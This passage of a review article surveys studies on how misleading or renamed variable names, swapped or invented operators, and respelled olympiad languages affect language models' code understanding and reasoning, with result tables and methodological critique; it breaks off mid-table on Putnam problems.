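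| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

Renaming lowered GPT-4o's score by 28.6 points on classes but only 3.3 on competition code. One reason is that variable names in competition code carry less information to begin with. Their median length is about two characters, compared with about eight in ClassEval. The purpose of competition code is also closer to its behaviour. For example, one function turns a string into a palindrome by changing letters symmetrically, which is both what the code does and what it is for. By contrast, the rules for updating a grid don't identify it as part of a game, although a reader who knows Minesweeper might recognise it.

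GPT-4o also acted as the judge, comparing each summary with a reference summary. It may have favoured its own summaries, but it would presumably have done so for both versions of the code, so this is unlikely to explain the large drop. A bigger concern is that if the reference summary includes the name "Minesweeper", an accurate description of the grid loses marks for not naming the game. The drop on classes therefore measures how much the names contributed to a good summary, and is weak evidence that the models misunderstood the code.

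Researchers can also measure what names contribute by asking a model to restore them. Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026), in *More Context, Mixed Results*, tried this on 51 Java projects whose class, function and data field names had been replaced with meaningless ones. The best setup identified the replaced names with an F1 score of 91.6%, a measure that penalises both missed names and false alarms. Restoring the exact originals was much harder, with a best result of 16.4% overall and 32.9% for data fields. Exact matching is strict, since it counts "getResource" as wrong where the programmer wrote "getURL". Even so, a program's structure often reveals a name's role without determining the name. Showing the models more of the surrounding code did not always help.

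### Four kinds of replacement name

For output prediction, Le and colleagues gave the models a program and an input and told them to work through it step by step. They compared four kinds of replacement name:

- placeholders such as "var1" and "method1";
- near-identical strings, made of long runs of characters that look alike;
- terms from another field, such as "adrenaline_fd";
- misleading names, such as "compute_max" for a function that adds numbers.

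The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a single attempt, averaged over five runs.

| Model and code | Original | Placeholders | Near-identical strings | Another field | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, competition | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder, competition | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3, competition | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
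| Llama 4 Maverick, competition | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4o, classes | 76.6 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, classes | 92.6 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek V3, classes | 90.0 | 85.5 | 69.3 | 89.8 | 88.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, classes | 81.1 | 83.4 | 72.0 | 79.9 | 80.8 |

On competition code, near-identical strings caused the largest drop in all four models, averaging 14 points, compared with 7 for placeholders and 3 for misleading names. Placeholders and near-identical strings both remove the original meaning, so lost meaning can't explain the difference. Near-identical strings probably cause a larger drop because they are hard to tell apart. A model that confuses two variables will get the wrong answer even if it understands every operation in the program. Such strings probably also split into awkward tokens, which would make them harder to copy accurately.

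Misleading names did surprisingly little harm on competition code. This may be because ordinary words are easy to tell apart, but that can't be the whole explanation, since terms from another field are also distinct and lowered scores by 9 points on average.

Le and colleagues describe double-digit drops on competition code in nearly all the models, but only 6 of the 16 comparisons in the table show a drop that large. The test sets were also small, with 37 classes and 96 competition solutions, because the researchers kept only programs with many branches to make the task demanding. One class accounts for 2.7 points, so Llama's gain of 2.3 points with placeholders is less than one class. Running each program five times reduces the randomness in the answers but doesn't make up for the small number of programs.

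DeepSeek V3's 20.7-point drop on classes with near-identical strings is harder to dismiss, because it amounts to nearly eight programs. When one correct answer in three attempts was enough, DeepSeek scored 92.5% with placeholders, almost the same as its 92.7% on the original classes, so its errors with placeholders were apparently occasional slips. With near-identical strings it scored only 73.8% even with three attempts, so it kept failing on many of the same programs.

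### Names as cues to remembered answers

Part of a drop could also occur because renaming stops a model from recalling memorised answers. Both collections are public, so a model may have seen some of the programs along with their outputs. Le and colleagues tested for this by having GPT-4o write new inputs that lead to different outputs. A model that gives the old output for a new input is probably remembering it. The researchers left out programs with only a few possible outputs, such as true or false, because a match could easily be a coincidence.

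With the original names, GPT-4o gave the old output for 13 competition programs. This fell to 5 when the names were replaced with near-identical strings and to 2 with misleading names. The corresponding counts for Llama 4 Maverick were 9, 5 and 3, while DeepSeek V3 never repeated an old output on competition code. On classes, repetition was close to zero even with the original names. The results suggest that familiar names can cue a model to recall an answer. The few repetitions that remained after renaming suggest that the program's structure can sometimes do the same, although some could also be due to chance or errors in working through the code.

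Loss of recall doesn't explain most of the drop in accuracy after renaming. Misleading names disrupted GPT-4o's recall the most but lowered its accuracy on competition code by only 0.6 points, while near-identical names lowered it by 14.2. DeepSeek V3 showed no recall of these programs and still lost 7.5 points with near-identical names. Confusion between similar names fits these results better.

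A name can also lead a model to recall a method rather than an answer. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) gives the example of a Java program with a function called "binomialCoefficient". The model recognised the name and calculated the result from the textbook formula, with little attention to the steps in the code. This is efficient when the function matches its name, but it would give the wrong prediction if the function had a bug.

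### Renamed code and frontier models

The models in those comparisons date from 2024 and 2025 and are not reasoning models. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, tested newer ones on CRUXEval, a public collection of short Python functions with inputs. They replaced the names in each function with names drawn at random from 50 popular Python projects, so that the new names were common but out of place. They also tried several changes that left the names alone:

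| What changed | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 Nano | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.2% | 97.2% | 99.2% |
| Names | 75.8% | 93.9% | 98.4% |
| Form of the code, such as swapped or added statements | 76.4% | 87.9% | 95.8% |
| Inputs | 79.6% | 96.6% | 99.4% |
| Instructions in the prompt | 76.2% | 97.1% | 99.4% |

The last two rows cover a slightly smaller set of programs, on which scores for the unchanged programs were nearly the same. Gemini 3 Pro's drop of 0.9 points under renaming is small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5 Nano's drop of 3.3 points is probably real but modest, and changing the form of the code lowered its score by nearly three times as much.

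GPT-5.2's score fell by 23.5 points on renamed code, but it fell by about as much when only the instructions changed and the code kept its original names, so the first drop isn't strong evidence of lexical anchoring. The new instructions told the model to keep track of data types and consider whether the code would raise an error. With them, GPT-5.2 wrongly predicted an error in about 4% of the cases it had previously answered correctly, which accounts for only a small part of the loss.

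The unusual result is GPT-5.2's 99.2%, which it achieved only with the published functions, inputs and prompt. The model may have memorised the answers in that exact form, or the original run may have differed in some unnoticed way. Spiess and colleagues used the default settings for all three models, under which GPT-5.2 may have done little reasoning. That could help explain why the much smaller GPT-5 Nano did better on every altered version. They suggest instead that GPT-5 Nano is a compressed model and that compression made it less sensitive to such changes. Comparing the models at several reasoning settings would help to decide between these explanations.

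CRUXEval is also a limited test of dependence on meaningful names. Every function in it is called "f", so the original names reveal little about purpose. Gemini 3 Pro's result shows that out-of-place names don't necessarily hurt a strong model's performance on short functions. It doesn't show how much worse such a model would do on long programs with many similar names.

### People reading the same code

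People also use names to understand code, so a fair comparison requires giving them the same task. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) asked 50 computer science undergraduates to predict the output of code. Obfuscation means deliberately making code hard to read without changing what it does. Each student had 75 minutes to answer 12 questions with paper and pencil, without running the code. The questions came from 20 short functions, ten in Python and ten in JavaScript, and each student saw only one version of any function.

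Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, then gave the same functions to seven small open models. The table includes the three models with the highest accuracy on the original code. It shows the percentage of correct answers for the original code, for uninformative names such as "var_bc5a", and for misleading names taken from other programs:

| Solver | Original | Uninformative names | Misleading names |
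|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 |
| Beginners | 34.2 | 26.7 | 26.3 |
| Intermediate students | 45.1 | 43.1 | 37.5 |
| "Experts" | 40.5 | 44.0 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.6 | 23.4 | 12.4 |

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen emphasise that experts improved with misleading names while no model showed this improvement. They take this as a sign that experts rely on the structure of the code. But the "experts" were undergraduates who reported more than a year's experience with the language. Their percentages correspond to 17 correct answers out of 42 on the original code and 15 out of 27 with misleading names, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The beginners' decline, which corresponds to a drop from 13 correct answers out of 38 to 10, is just as uncertain.

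With misleading names, the students' accuracy rose from 37.5% to 50.0% in Python but fell from 43.3% to 26.2% in JavaScript, so the small overall change for people is an average of a gain and a loss. It's hard to say what caused the difference, because the two languages had different functions and different renaming tools. The comparison also understates what names normally contribute, because Nguyen and colleagues had replaced the function's name with a neutral one even in the "original" version. Only the misleading version gave the function a meaningful name.

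The effect on response time was clearer. Students spent an average of 140 seconds on original code and about a minute longer on the altered versions. With most kinds of alteration, correct answers tended to be faster than wrong ones, but with misleading names they were slower. Students who answered quickly may have trusted the names, while those who took longer may have traced what the code did. Gemini 3.1 Pro likewise used more reasoning on renamed planning tasks.

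The models' results come from many more answers, 500 for each version, though on the same 20 functions. They average over 21 kinds of prompt, some deliberately made harder, for instance by limiting the model to 50 tokens. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, scored no lower with uninformative names than with the original ones, but 12 points lower with misleading names, which evidently interfered with its reasoning. Most of this drop came from JavaScript, where the score fell from 58% to 38%, compared with 70% to 65% in Python. With only ten functions per language, a few unlucky replacement names could have had a large effect.

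Four reasoning models tended to do worse on the questions that the students found harder, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.47. The other three models showed almost no such relationship. Phi-4 Mini had the highest correlation but answered only about 4% of the questions correctly, so the correlation did not require similar ability.

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen also tested whether misleading names make models confidently wrong. On a separate set of 50 tasks, they compared the models' confidence in wrong answers under misleading and uninformative names. Confidence was higher with misleading names on 24 tasks and lower on 26, so there was no general increase. They did find more confident errors where the names had moved especially far from their original meaning and the model was unusually uncertain about the names it was writing, but only 80 answers fell into that group.

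### Wrong names that survive correct understanding

*On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) reports tests of two ways to reduce errors caused by misleading names in code, using GPT-3.5-turbo and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, both older models. One added worked examples with altered names and correct answers to the prompt. The other warned that the names might have changed and told the model to replace them with neutral ones before answering. Even with the better method, both models scored about the same on code with misleading names as they did without it. Both did better on code that already had neutral names than when they were told to replace the misleading names themselves.

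*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) found a similar resistance to warnings in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model. The main test program simulates a network of points that push each other apart. Guzmán Lorenzo renamed "repulsion" to "attraction" and "damping", which slows movement, to "amplification". An obfuscation program then encoded the names and scrambled the order of the code, and Claude had to reconstruct a readable version.

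Claude kept the wrong names in its reconstructed code in every baseline run. Yet in 15 of 17 runs it also described the operations correctly, for example by writing "Repulsion force strength" in a comment beside a setting called "attraction". Four differently worded prompts, including one that warned of adversarial names, made no difference in 12 runs. Changing the task had a much larger effect:

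| Task given to Claude | Runs that kept "attraction" | Runs that kept "amplification" |
|---|---|---|
| Deobfuscate the code | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Rewrite it with correct names | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Write a fresh implementation | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

A check found that the fresh versions kept the main parts of the algorithm. Claude could therefore work out suitable names from the obfuscated code, but it usually didn't use them when asked to deobfuscate it.

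Guzmán Lorenzo first thought that wrong names survived because they were plausible. "Attraction", a physics term, always survived, while Claude corrected electrical engineering names such as "inductance" in all five runs. But the engineering names all came from one field, which may have made it obvious that the whole vocabulary was out of place. The matched controls tested this with words of the same length as the plausible ones but unrelated to the operation. "Combustion" replaced "repulsion" and survived in all five runs, even when all the other settings had equally unrelated names, so plausibility was not necessary. A consistent vocabulary from the wrong field may prompt correction where a random mixture doesn't, although results with a financial vocabulary were mixed.

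The same pattern appeared in a second program, which finds a path through a grid. In all five runs, Claude kept "invoice" as the name of a function that estimates distance, but it corrected the names when asked to write the program from scratch. It had corrected misleading names in readable code in the exploratory tests, though each of those was run only once.

This small study tested two programs, almost entirely on one model. Guzmán Lorenzo designed the programs and scored the comments alone, knowing which names were wrong, and also runs a website whose code uses this kind of protection. The finding that the names survived is better supported than the count of correct comments, because a program scored it and a second model's blind scores matched the program's on 17 of 20 responses.

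Keeping the names may not be a mistake, since someone who asks for deobfuscated code may want the original programmer's names, and the encoded list was the best evidence of those. The comments were correct, so "attraction" probably had not misled Claude about the force. A test that scored only the names in the code would not have included this evidence of Claude's understanding.

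## Programming languages whose own words are exchanged or invented

Programmers choose the names of variables, so "total" can hold something different in each program. The programming language itself supplies words and signs such as "print", "while" and "+", and "+" means addition in nearly all the code a model has seen. A tester can override that meaning by stating a new one in the prompt, which then defines everything the task requires.

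The tester can swap the meanings of two familiar signs or invent signs for familiar meanings. Invented signs have no old meaning to interfere, whereas swapping creates the same kind of conflict as flipped category labels, and probably a stronger one than a misleading variable name.

### Two exchanged Python functions

Python has built-in functions that any program can use without defining them. For example, "len" returns the length of a list and "print" displays something on the screen. A program can also reassign these names. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, used this feature in prompts such as:

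```python
len, print = print, len
def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

The first line exchanges the two functions' names, and the text in quotation marks describes what the new function should do. The new function's body would normally be `print(len(x))`. After the exchange, `print` returns a length and `len` displays its input, so the correct body is `len(print(x))`. For a list of three items, `print(x)` returns 3 and `len` displays it. The usual body would display the whole list and then stop with an error.

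Miceli-Barone and colleagues made 1,000 such problems from functions in public GitHub code, each time exchanging two built-in functions that the code used. They compared the probability each model gave to the original body, which the exchange had made wrong, with the probability it gave to the same body with the two names exchanged. They tested seven families of models, including GPT-3, Meta's OPT and Google's FLAN-T5. Every model gave the wrong body the higher probability every time, for an accuracy of 0%.

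The finding that larger models did worse refers to how strongly they preferred the wrong body, since accuracy can't fall below zero. This preference was measured by loss, which rises as the correct body's share of the probability shrinks. A model that gives the correct body 1% and one that gives it 0.1% both choose wrongly, but the second has the higher loss. Loss rose with model size in OPT, GPT-3 and InstructGPT (versions of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions), with correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. The trend was weak or absent in FLAN-T5 and in CodeGen, a family trained on code. It was reversed in OpenAI's Codex, but that comparison had only two models.

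Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that the models relied on shallow, mostly lexical regularities instead of understanding the code. One line of code was indeed not enough to change the models' predictions. But a model trained to predict text estimates what people are likely to write, and hardly anyone writes `len(print(x))`. The training data may also have included some of the original functions, which would favour the wrong body, perhaps more so in larger models, which memorise more. A model that has learned ordinary code better will favour the usual body more strongly unless it accounts for the exchange.

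A second test avoided part of this problem by showing chat models both programs and asking which was correct. Guessing would have scored 50%, but the models usually chose the familiar, incorrect program. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 scored below 4%, and two Claude models from Anthropic scored between 10% and 18%, with the larger one ahead. In a few informal conversations, hints over several turns did not get GPT-4 to the right answer.

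### Acting as the interpreter of a small language

An interpreter is a program that carries out the instructions in another program. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, asked models to act as one. Their test, PLSemanticsBench, uses a simplified version of the language C. The prompt contains a program and a complete set of formal rules for running it, and tells the model to use only those rules. One of the rules covers addition:

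```text
      v3 = v1 + v2
------------------------
<v1 + v2, σ, χ>  →  v3
```

The part below the line describes a situation in the program and what it turns into, and the part above gives the condition for that change. The symbol σ stands for the current values of the variables and χ for the running loops. Suppose a is 10, b is 23 and the program reaches the line `ans = (a + b);`. Other rules first look up the variables, which leaves 10 + 23. The addition rule then applies with v1 = 10 and v2 = 23, so v3 is 33, and another rule stores 33 in "ans".

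In the exchanged version, "+" means subtraction, so the same line gives −13. This version also swaps multiplication with division, "less than" with "greater than", "equal" with "not equal", and "and" with "or". Keywords such as "while" keep their meanings. In the invented version, rare letters from the Caucasian Albanian script replace both the operators and the keywords. If ★ is the new sign for addition, `(a ★ b)` gives 33.

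The test's three tasks are to give the final value of every variable, to list in order the rules that a short piece of code uses, and to write out the whole run with the rule and the variables' values at each step. The table shows the percentage of 162 short programs, adapted by hand from coding problems, for which models got all the final values right. Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote the rules in two notations. The small-step notation, used in the example above, divides a run into the smallest possible steps, while the K notation covers more in each rule.

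| Model | K: standard | K: exchanged | K: invented | Small-step: standard | Small-step: exchanged | Small-step: invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26 | 6 | 8 | 24 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, step by step | 78 | 2 | 38 | 65 | 3 | 27 |
| Llama-3.3 70B, step by step | 75 | 3 | 56 | 77 | 2 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 93 | 21 | 72 | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 71 | 82 | 98 | 7 | 86 |
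| o3-mini | 100 | 41 | 84 | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 79 | 94 | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 97 | 94 | 99 | 98 | 100 |

The last five are reasoning models. Telling GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step greatly improved its score with standard operators, but it was still almost always wrong with exchanged ones. Step-by-step reasoning helps only if each step uses the new meaning. A model that still treats + as addition and carefully computes 10 + 23 = 33 will reach the wrong answer more reliably than one that guesses.

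Inability to read the notation doesn't seem to explain the failures. In a preliminary test with five options per question, models matched formal rules to English descriptions, and most scored close to 100%, including on the exchanged rules. The rule-listing task gives similar evidence. With exchanged operators in K notation, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score fell from 79% to 66% when it listed rules, but from 93% to 21% when it computed final values. Perhaps it could often find the new rule for "+" but still added the numbers, as "+" normally requires. The two tasks used different code, though, and some of the rule lists may not have involved exchanged operators.

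Writing out a program's whole run was difficult whether the operators were standard or exchanged. Only four models got any runs completely right. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 32% right with standard operators and 35% with exchanged ones in the small-step notation, so most of the difficulty did not come from unfamiliar meanings.

Gemini's near-perfect results on final values did not extend to much more complicated programs. Thimmaiah and colleagues also tested programs that a language model had translated from C++, with a median of 106 lines, and randomly generated programs with a median of 794 lines. In K notation, exchanging the operators lowered Gemini's score from 94% to 85% on the translated programs and from 69% to 26% on the random ones. The two sets take about the same number of steps to run (medians of 180 and 190), so errors accumulating over a long run can't explain the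 difference. Gemini apparently applied the new meanings less reliably in long, deeply nested code.

### Exchange compared with invention

Exchanging operators nearly always lowered scores on final values more than inventing signs did. Llama-3.3 70B, reasoning step by step in K notation, lost 72 points with exchanged operators and 19 with invented signs. This is strong evidence that learned meanings interfered. If the models' main problem had been the lack of a familiar meaning, the invented version should have been harder, especially since it also replaced the keywords. The main exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro on the short programs, where neither change lowered its score by more than six points.

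Scores still fall when the signs have no familiar meaning. GPT-4o-mini lost 40 points with invented signs when it reasoned step by step in K notation. Tokenizers often split rare letters into several tokens, so Thimmaiah and colleagues repeated the test with signs that were each a single token for this model. Its scores fell slightly further, from 18.1% to 16.9% in K notation. They conclude that token splitting was not the main cause of the drop, which seems right for GPT-4o-mini, but they checked no other model. The 18.1% is also well below the 38% in their main results for what should be the same condition, and they don't explain the difference.

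With exchanged operators, QwQ 32B scored 71% when the rules were in K notation and 7% when they were in small-step notation. The new meanings were the same in both, so the model's ability to use them depended heavily on how the prompt stated them. This is a reason not to attribute every failure to an inability to override the usual meanings. K notation may have helped because it writes the arithmetic operation as "+Int", which distinguishes it from the "+" in the program. The small-step rules use "+" for both, which may be confusing once the program's "+" means subtraction. But o3-mini did better in the small-step notation, so this can't be a general explanation.

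Thimmaiah and colleagues also leave unclear whether the programs changed along with the rules, describing the program text as identical in one place and transformed in another. If they rewrote each "+" as "−" to match the new rules, the exchange was a consistent renaming and the final values stayed the same. If they left the text unchanged, the programs computed something else, and some may have become easier or harder to run.

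A follow-up study found that invented signs lowered scores more than exchanged operators did, the opposite of the earlier result. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) used the same small language but asked models only whether a program would run successfully and, if not, which rule it would violate. On the short programs, the median drop across models and notations was 32 points with invented signs and 19 with exchanged operators.

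The choice of errors probably explains the reversal. One-sixth of the programs were valid, and the rest were divided equally among five errors:

- "break" outside a loop;
- "continue" outside a loop;
- division by zero;
- taking a remainder after division by zero;
- use of an undeclared variable.

Of these errors, only division by zero directly involves an exchanged operator. After the exchange, programs divide with "*", so an error such as `3045 * 0` looks harmless to a model that still reads "*" as multiplication. A model that ignored the new meanings could still get the other five-sixths of the programs right, or about 83%. No model scored above 81% on the short programs with exchanged operators. The invented version also replaced "break" and "continue", and Marinov and colleagues found that errors involving those two words became especially hard to identify.

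The two studies are therefore compatible. An exchange hurts a model's performance much more when the answer depends on the exchanged signs, as final values usually do, than when the model can ignore them.

### Model size since 2023

No repeat of the Python experiment on models from 2025 or 2026 appears to have been published, so it's unclear whether its size trend still holds. The interpreter studies offer only indirect evidence, because they measure correct answers instead of the strength of a preference for the wrong one. Marinov and colleagues tested several sizes from the same families. These are the percentages for short programs with K notation, when the models reasoned step by step:

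| Model | Standard | Exchanged | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 3B | 94 | 76 | 54 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 99 | 79 | 77 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 99 | 79 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 32 | 25 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 69 | 49 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 96 | 74 | 78 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 99 | 81 | 72 |

Larger models generally scored higher with exchanged operators, reversing the 2023 trend. But the scores rose only towards 83%, which a model could reach by using the old meanings, so they don't show that larger models were better at adopting the new ones. In the three Ministral models, the drop didn't shrink with size: it was 18, 20 and 20 points. With invented signs, where old meanings were no help, their drop fell from 40 points to 22 and then 8. The larger Ministral models therefore seem better at learning new signs, but no better at overriding the meanings of old ones.

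The final-value results from Thimmaiah and colleagues suggest that training matters more than size. With exchanged operators in K notation, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 2%, while QwQ, with less than half as many parameters, scored 71%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which is the same size as QwQ, scored 21%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, so at least one large model of 2025 could follow an exchange almost perfectly on short programs. This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that larger models do worse. Neither study tested the frontier models of 2026.

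## Contest problems with respelled languages and renamed variables

A model that solves a published contest problem may have worked out the answer or remembered it, since its training data may have included the problem and its solution. Renaming the problem's terms is one way to check, because a model that relies on a memorised answer should do worse on the renamed version. GPT-4o showed this kind of memory in code tests, where it sometimes gave a program's old output for a new input. But a lower score on the renamed version is evidence of memorisation only if the new terms haven't also made the problem harder.

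### Respelling a language

Linguistics olympiads are contests for school students. A typical problem gives words or sentences in a little-known language with their English translations, and the solver has to find the language's rules and translate something new. Students need no previous knowledge of the language. Here is a small invented example, with two ways of respelling it:

| English | Original | Careful respelling | Careless respelling |
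|---|---|---|---|
| bird, birds | sulap, sulapta | larek, larekte | sulap, sulapta |
| stone, stones | nerik, nerikta | simop, simopte | nerig, nerigta |
| river, rivers | molub, molubda | nurag, nuragde | molub, molubda |
| tree, trees | sareg, ? | lemib, ? | sarek, ? |
| Answer | saregda | lemibde | sarekda |

In the original, the plural ending is "-ta" after p or k and "-da" after b. No example ends in g, so the solver has to infer its ending from the fact that g, like b, is voiced, meaning that the vocal cords vibrate. The careful respelling changes nearly every letter, and it swaps p with k and b with g, so the ending still depends on voicing. The careless respelling also replaces letters consistently, but it swaps only k and g. The ending "-ta" then follows p and g while "-da" follows b, and the solver cannot work out which ending goes with k.

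Bean, Hellsten and colleagues (2024) built *LINGOLY*, a test made from UK Linguistics Olympiad problems. To penalise memorisation, they compared each model's score with its score when the prompt left out the example translations. Using rare languages guarded only partly against memorisation. In *UNVEILING*, Choudhary, Srivatsa and colleagues (2025) studied what makes such puzzles hard for models. They dropped 22 of 45 LINGOLY puzzles after checking what models could answer without the example translations. Some of the languages, such as Nepali, are fairly well known, and the puzzles are online.

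In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) respelled 82 of the UK problems. Experts wrote separate rules for each problem on which letters could be exchanged. The rules treat combinations such as "sh" as one unit and preserve the sound patterns needed for the solution. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" is "-siz", "-suz", "-süz" or "-sız", depending on the vowel before it. The vowels form four pairs, such as e with i and o with u, and a respelling may exchange whole pairs but not split them. The experts also kept loanwords that could help a solver, such as a word resembling "box" in a problem about the language Taa. They removed language and place names that might identify the language.

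A program then generated up to six respelled versions of each problem. Together with the originals, these contained 6,995 question parts. An answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly.

### What models lose

The best models scored about 59% on the original problems, and GPT-5 had the highest score on the respelled ones, 48%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 44% on the respelled problems when it reasoned first and 30% when it didn't. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 31% at its high reasoning setting and 13% at its low one, where it often ran out of tokens and returned no answer. GPT-5 scored 81% on the easiest level and about 31% on the hardest, so unfamiliar spelling is far from the only source of difficulty.

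Khouja and colleagues also scored each question by its worst result across versions, which lowered GPT-5's score to 29%. They take this as a sign that its reasoning is brittle. But some of the drop would occur even if spelling had no effect, because the worst of several attempts is normally below the average.

The drop in scores after respelling has up to three causes: the model can't recall the published answers, it can't use its knowledge of the language, and the new spelling may itself make the problems harder. Knowledge of the language clearly plays a part. GPT-4o correctly translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh without seeing any of the problem's examples. With the examples removed, it scored 8% on the original problems and 2% on the respelled ones.

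The drop was also larger for well-known languages. Averaged across models, it was 59 points on both a Japanese and a Finnish problem, and 57 on an Italian one. Khouja and colleagues used a language's number of speakers to estimate how much text models had seen in it, and found that this number was reliably related to the drop at the two hardest levels. It is a rough measure, since Finnish has far fewer speakers than Japanese but showed the same drop. Still, the result is hard to explain by awkward spelling alone, because the respelled words look equally strange whether the original language is well known or obscure.

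To test for memory of the answers, Khouja and colleagues used five problems from the 2025 olympiad before anyone had published them online:

| Model | Original | Respelled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 25% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 9% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 10% | 8% |

All four models scored lower on the respelled versions, although none could have memorised the answers. If memory contributed to scores on published problems, the drop here should be smaller, but five problems are too few to show whether it was. The title of the paper's first version, by Khouja, Korgul and colleagues (2025), described the work as separating memorisation from reasoning. The later title refers to separating reasoning from knowledge, which fits the evidence better.

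### Is the new spelling harder for people?

Khouja and colleagues measured the third part of the drop, added difficulty, in a randomised trial. They recruited 172 university graduates who spoke only English and gave each person one of six easy problems. Half of the participants got a respelled version. The problems used languages that an online translator couldn't help with, such as Kabyle and Warlpiri. The participants had almost certainly never learned these languages or seen the problems, so any drop in their scores would have to come mainly from the respelling.

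People averaged 21.7% on the original versions and 16.0% on the respelled ones. The 5.7-point drop was just significant in one test (p = 0.041) and just short of significance in another (p = 0.059), so respelling apparently makes the problems somewhat harder. Khouja and colleagues suggest that the odd-looking words discouraged people, who tended to spend less time on the respelled problems. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad confirmed that the same reasoning solved both versions. Both said they found the respelled problems harder because they knew the original spellings and the new ones were disorienting.

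The trial gives only a rough estimate of this effect. About half of the participants did no better than guessing, so many scores could not fall much, and the effect on capable solvers or on hard problems may be quite different. Results also varied between problems, from a loss of 16 points on Kabyle to a gain of 5 on Warlpiri.

The comparison with models is even less clear, because the paper gives two sets of figures for the same six problems and doesn't explain the difference. In the main text, the models' average falls by 8.6 points, from about 45% to 37%. In the appendix, it falls by 12.8 points, from 27.8% to 15.0%. Models therefore lost 19% of their original score by the first set of figures and 46% by the second. People lost about 26% of theirs, so whether models lost a larger share than people depends on which set is used.

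The main text also reports that reasoning models dropped by only 5.8 points, about the same as people, so added difficulty could account for their whole drop on these six languages. This is consistent with the 59-point drop on Japanese, because models have much less knowledge of Kabyle or Warlpiri that respelling could keep them from using.

Respelled words could also be harder for a model because they produce unfamiliar tokens, a problem people don't have. Khouja and colleagues made one multilingual model, Aya 23, process the words letter by letter, and its scores didn't improve. But it scored below 10% throughout, so the result is weak evidence about stronger models.

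### New problems instead of new spellings

The newest models in the *LingOly-TOO* comparison date from 2025, and nobody appears to have published scores on it for 2026 models. The best recent evidence comes from *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026), which tested models without respelling on the five individual problems of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad before the problems were released. Members of the official jury graded selected systems' answers with the rubrics they used for the students, and Claude Opus 4.8 earned a score equivalent to a gold medal.

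Earlier studies had found that even frontier models did poorly on such problems. New problems rule out memorised answers without adding difficulty from strange spelling, although a model may still know the language. Sánchez and colleagues found that the models had some knowledge of a few of the languages, but that it did not significantly help them. This is compatible with the results of Khouja and colleagues, because the olympiad chose very little-known languages such as Iquito and Komnzo. However, each problem is new only once, while respelling can turn an old problem into many new versions.

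### Renamed variables in the Putnam competition

The Putnam is a mathematics competition for university students in North America. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, collected all 1,051 of its problems from 1938 to 2024 and made five new versions of each. Four of these change only the variable names. The fifth, which the researchers call a kernel rewrite, changes the mathematical setting and the answer but keeps the overall plan of the solution.

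One problem from 1938 concerns a buoy made of a cylinder with a cone at each end. For a fixed surface area, the solver has to find the proportions that give the largest volume. The original uses V for volume, r for radius and h for height, and the renamed versions replace these with:

- descriptive names, such as "radius" and "altitude";
- unrelated words, such as "monument" and "daybreak";
- misleading names, such as "surfacearea" for the volume;
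- random strings, such as "qzxwvtnp".

The kernel rewrite gives the buoy one cone instead of two. The solver still writes down the surface and volume, eliminates a variable and finds the maximum, but the ratio of height to radius is no longer 2√5/5. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt by six of the 18 models, along with the average for all 18:

| Model | Original | Descriptive | Unrelated | Misleading | Random strings | Changed setting |
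|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4 | 75.2 | 74.3 | 72.8 | 72.9 | 63.5 |
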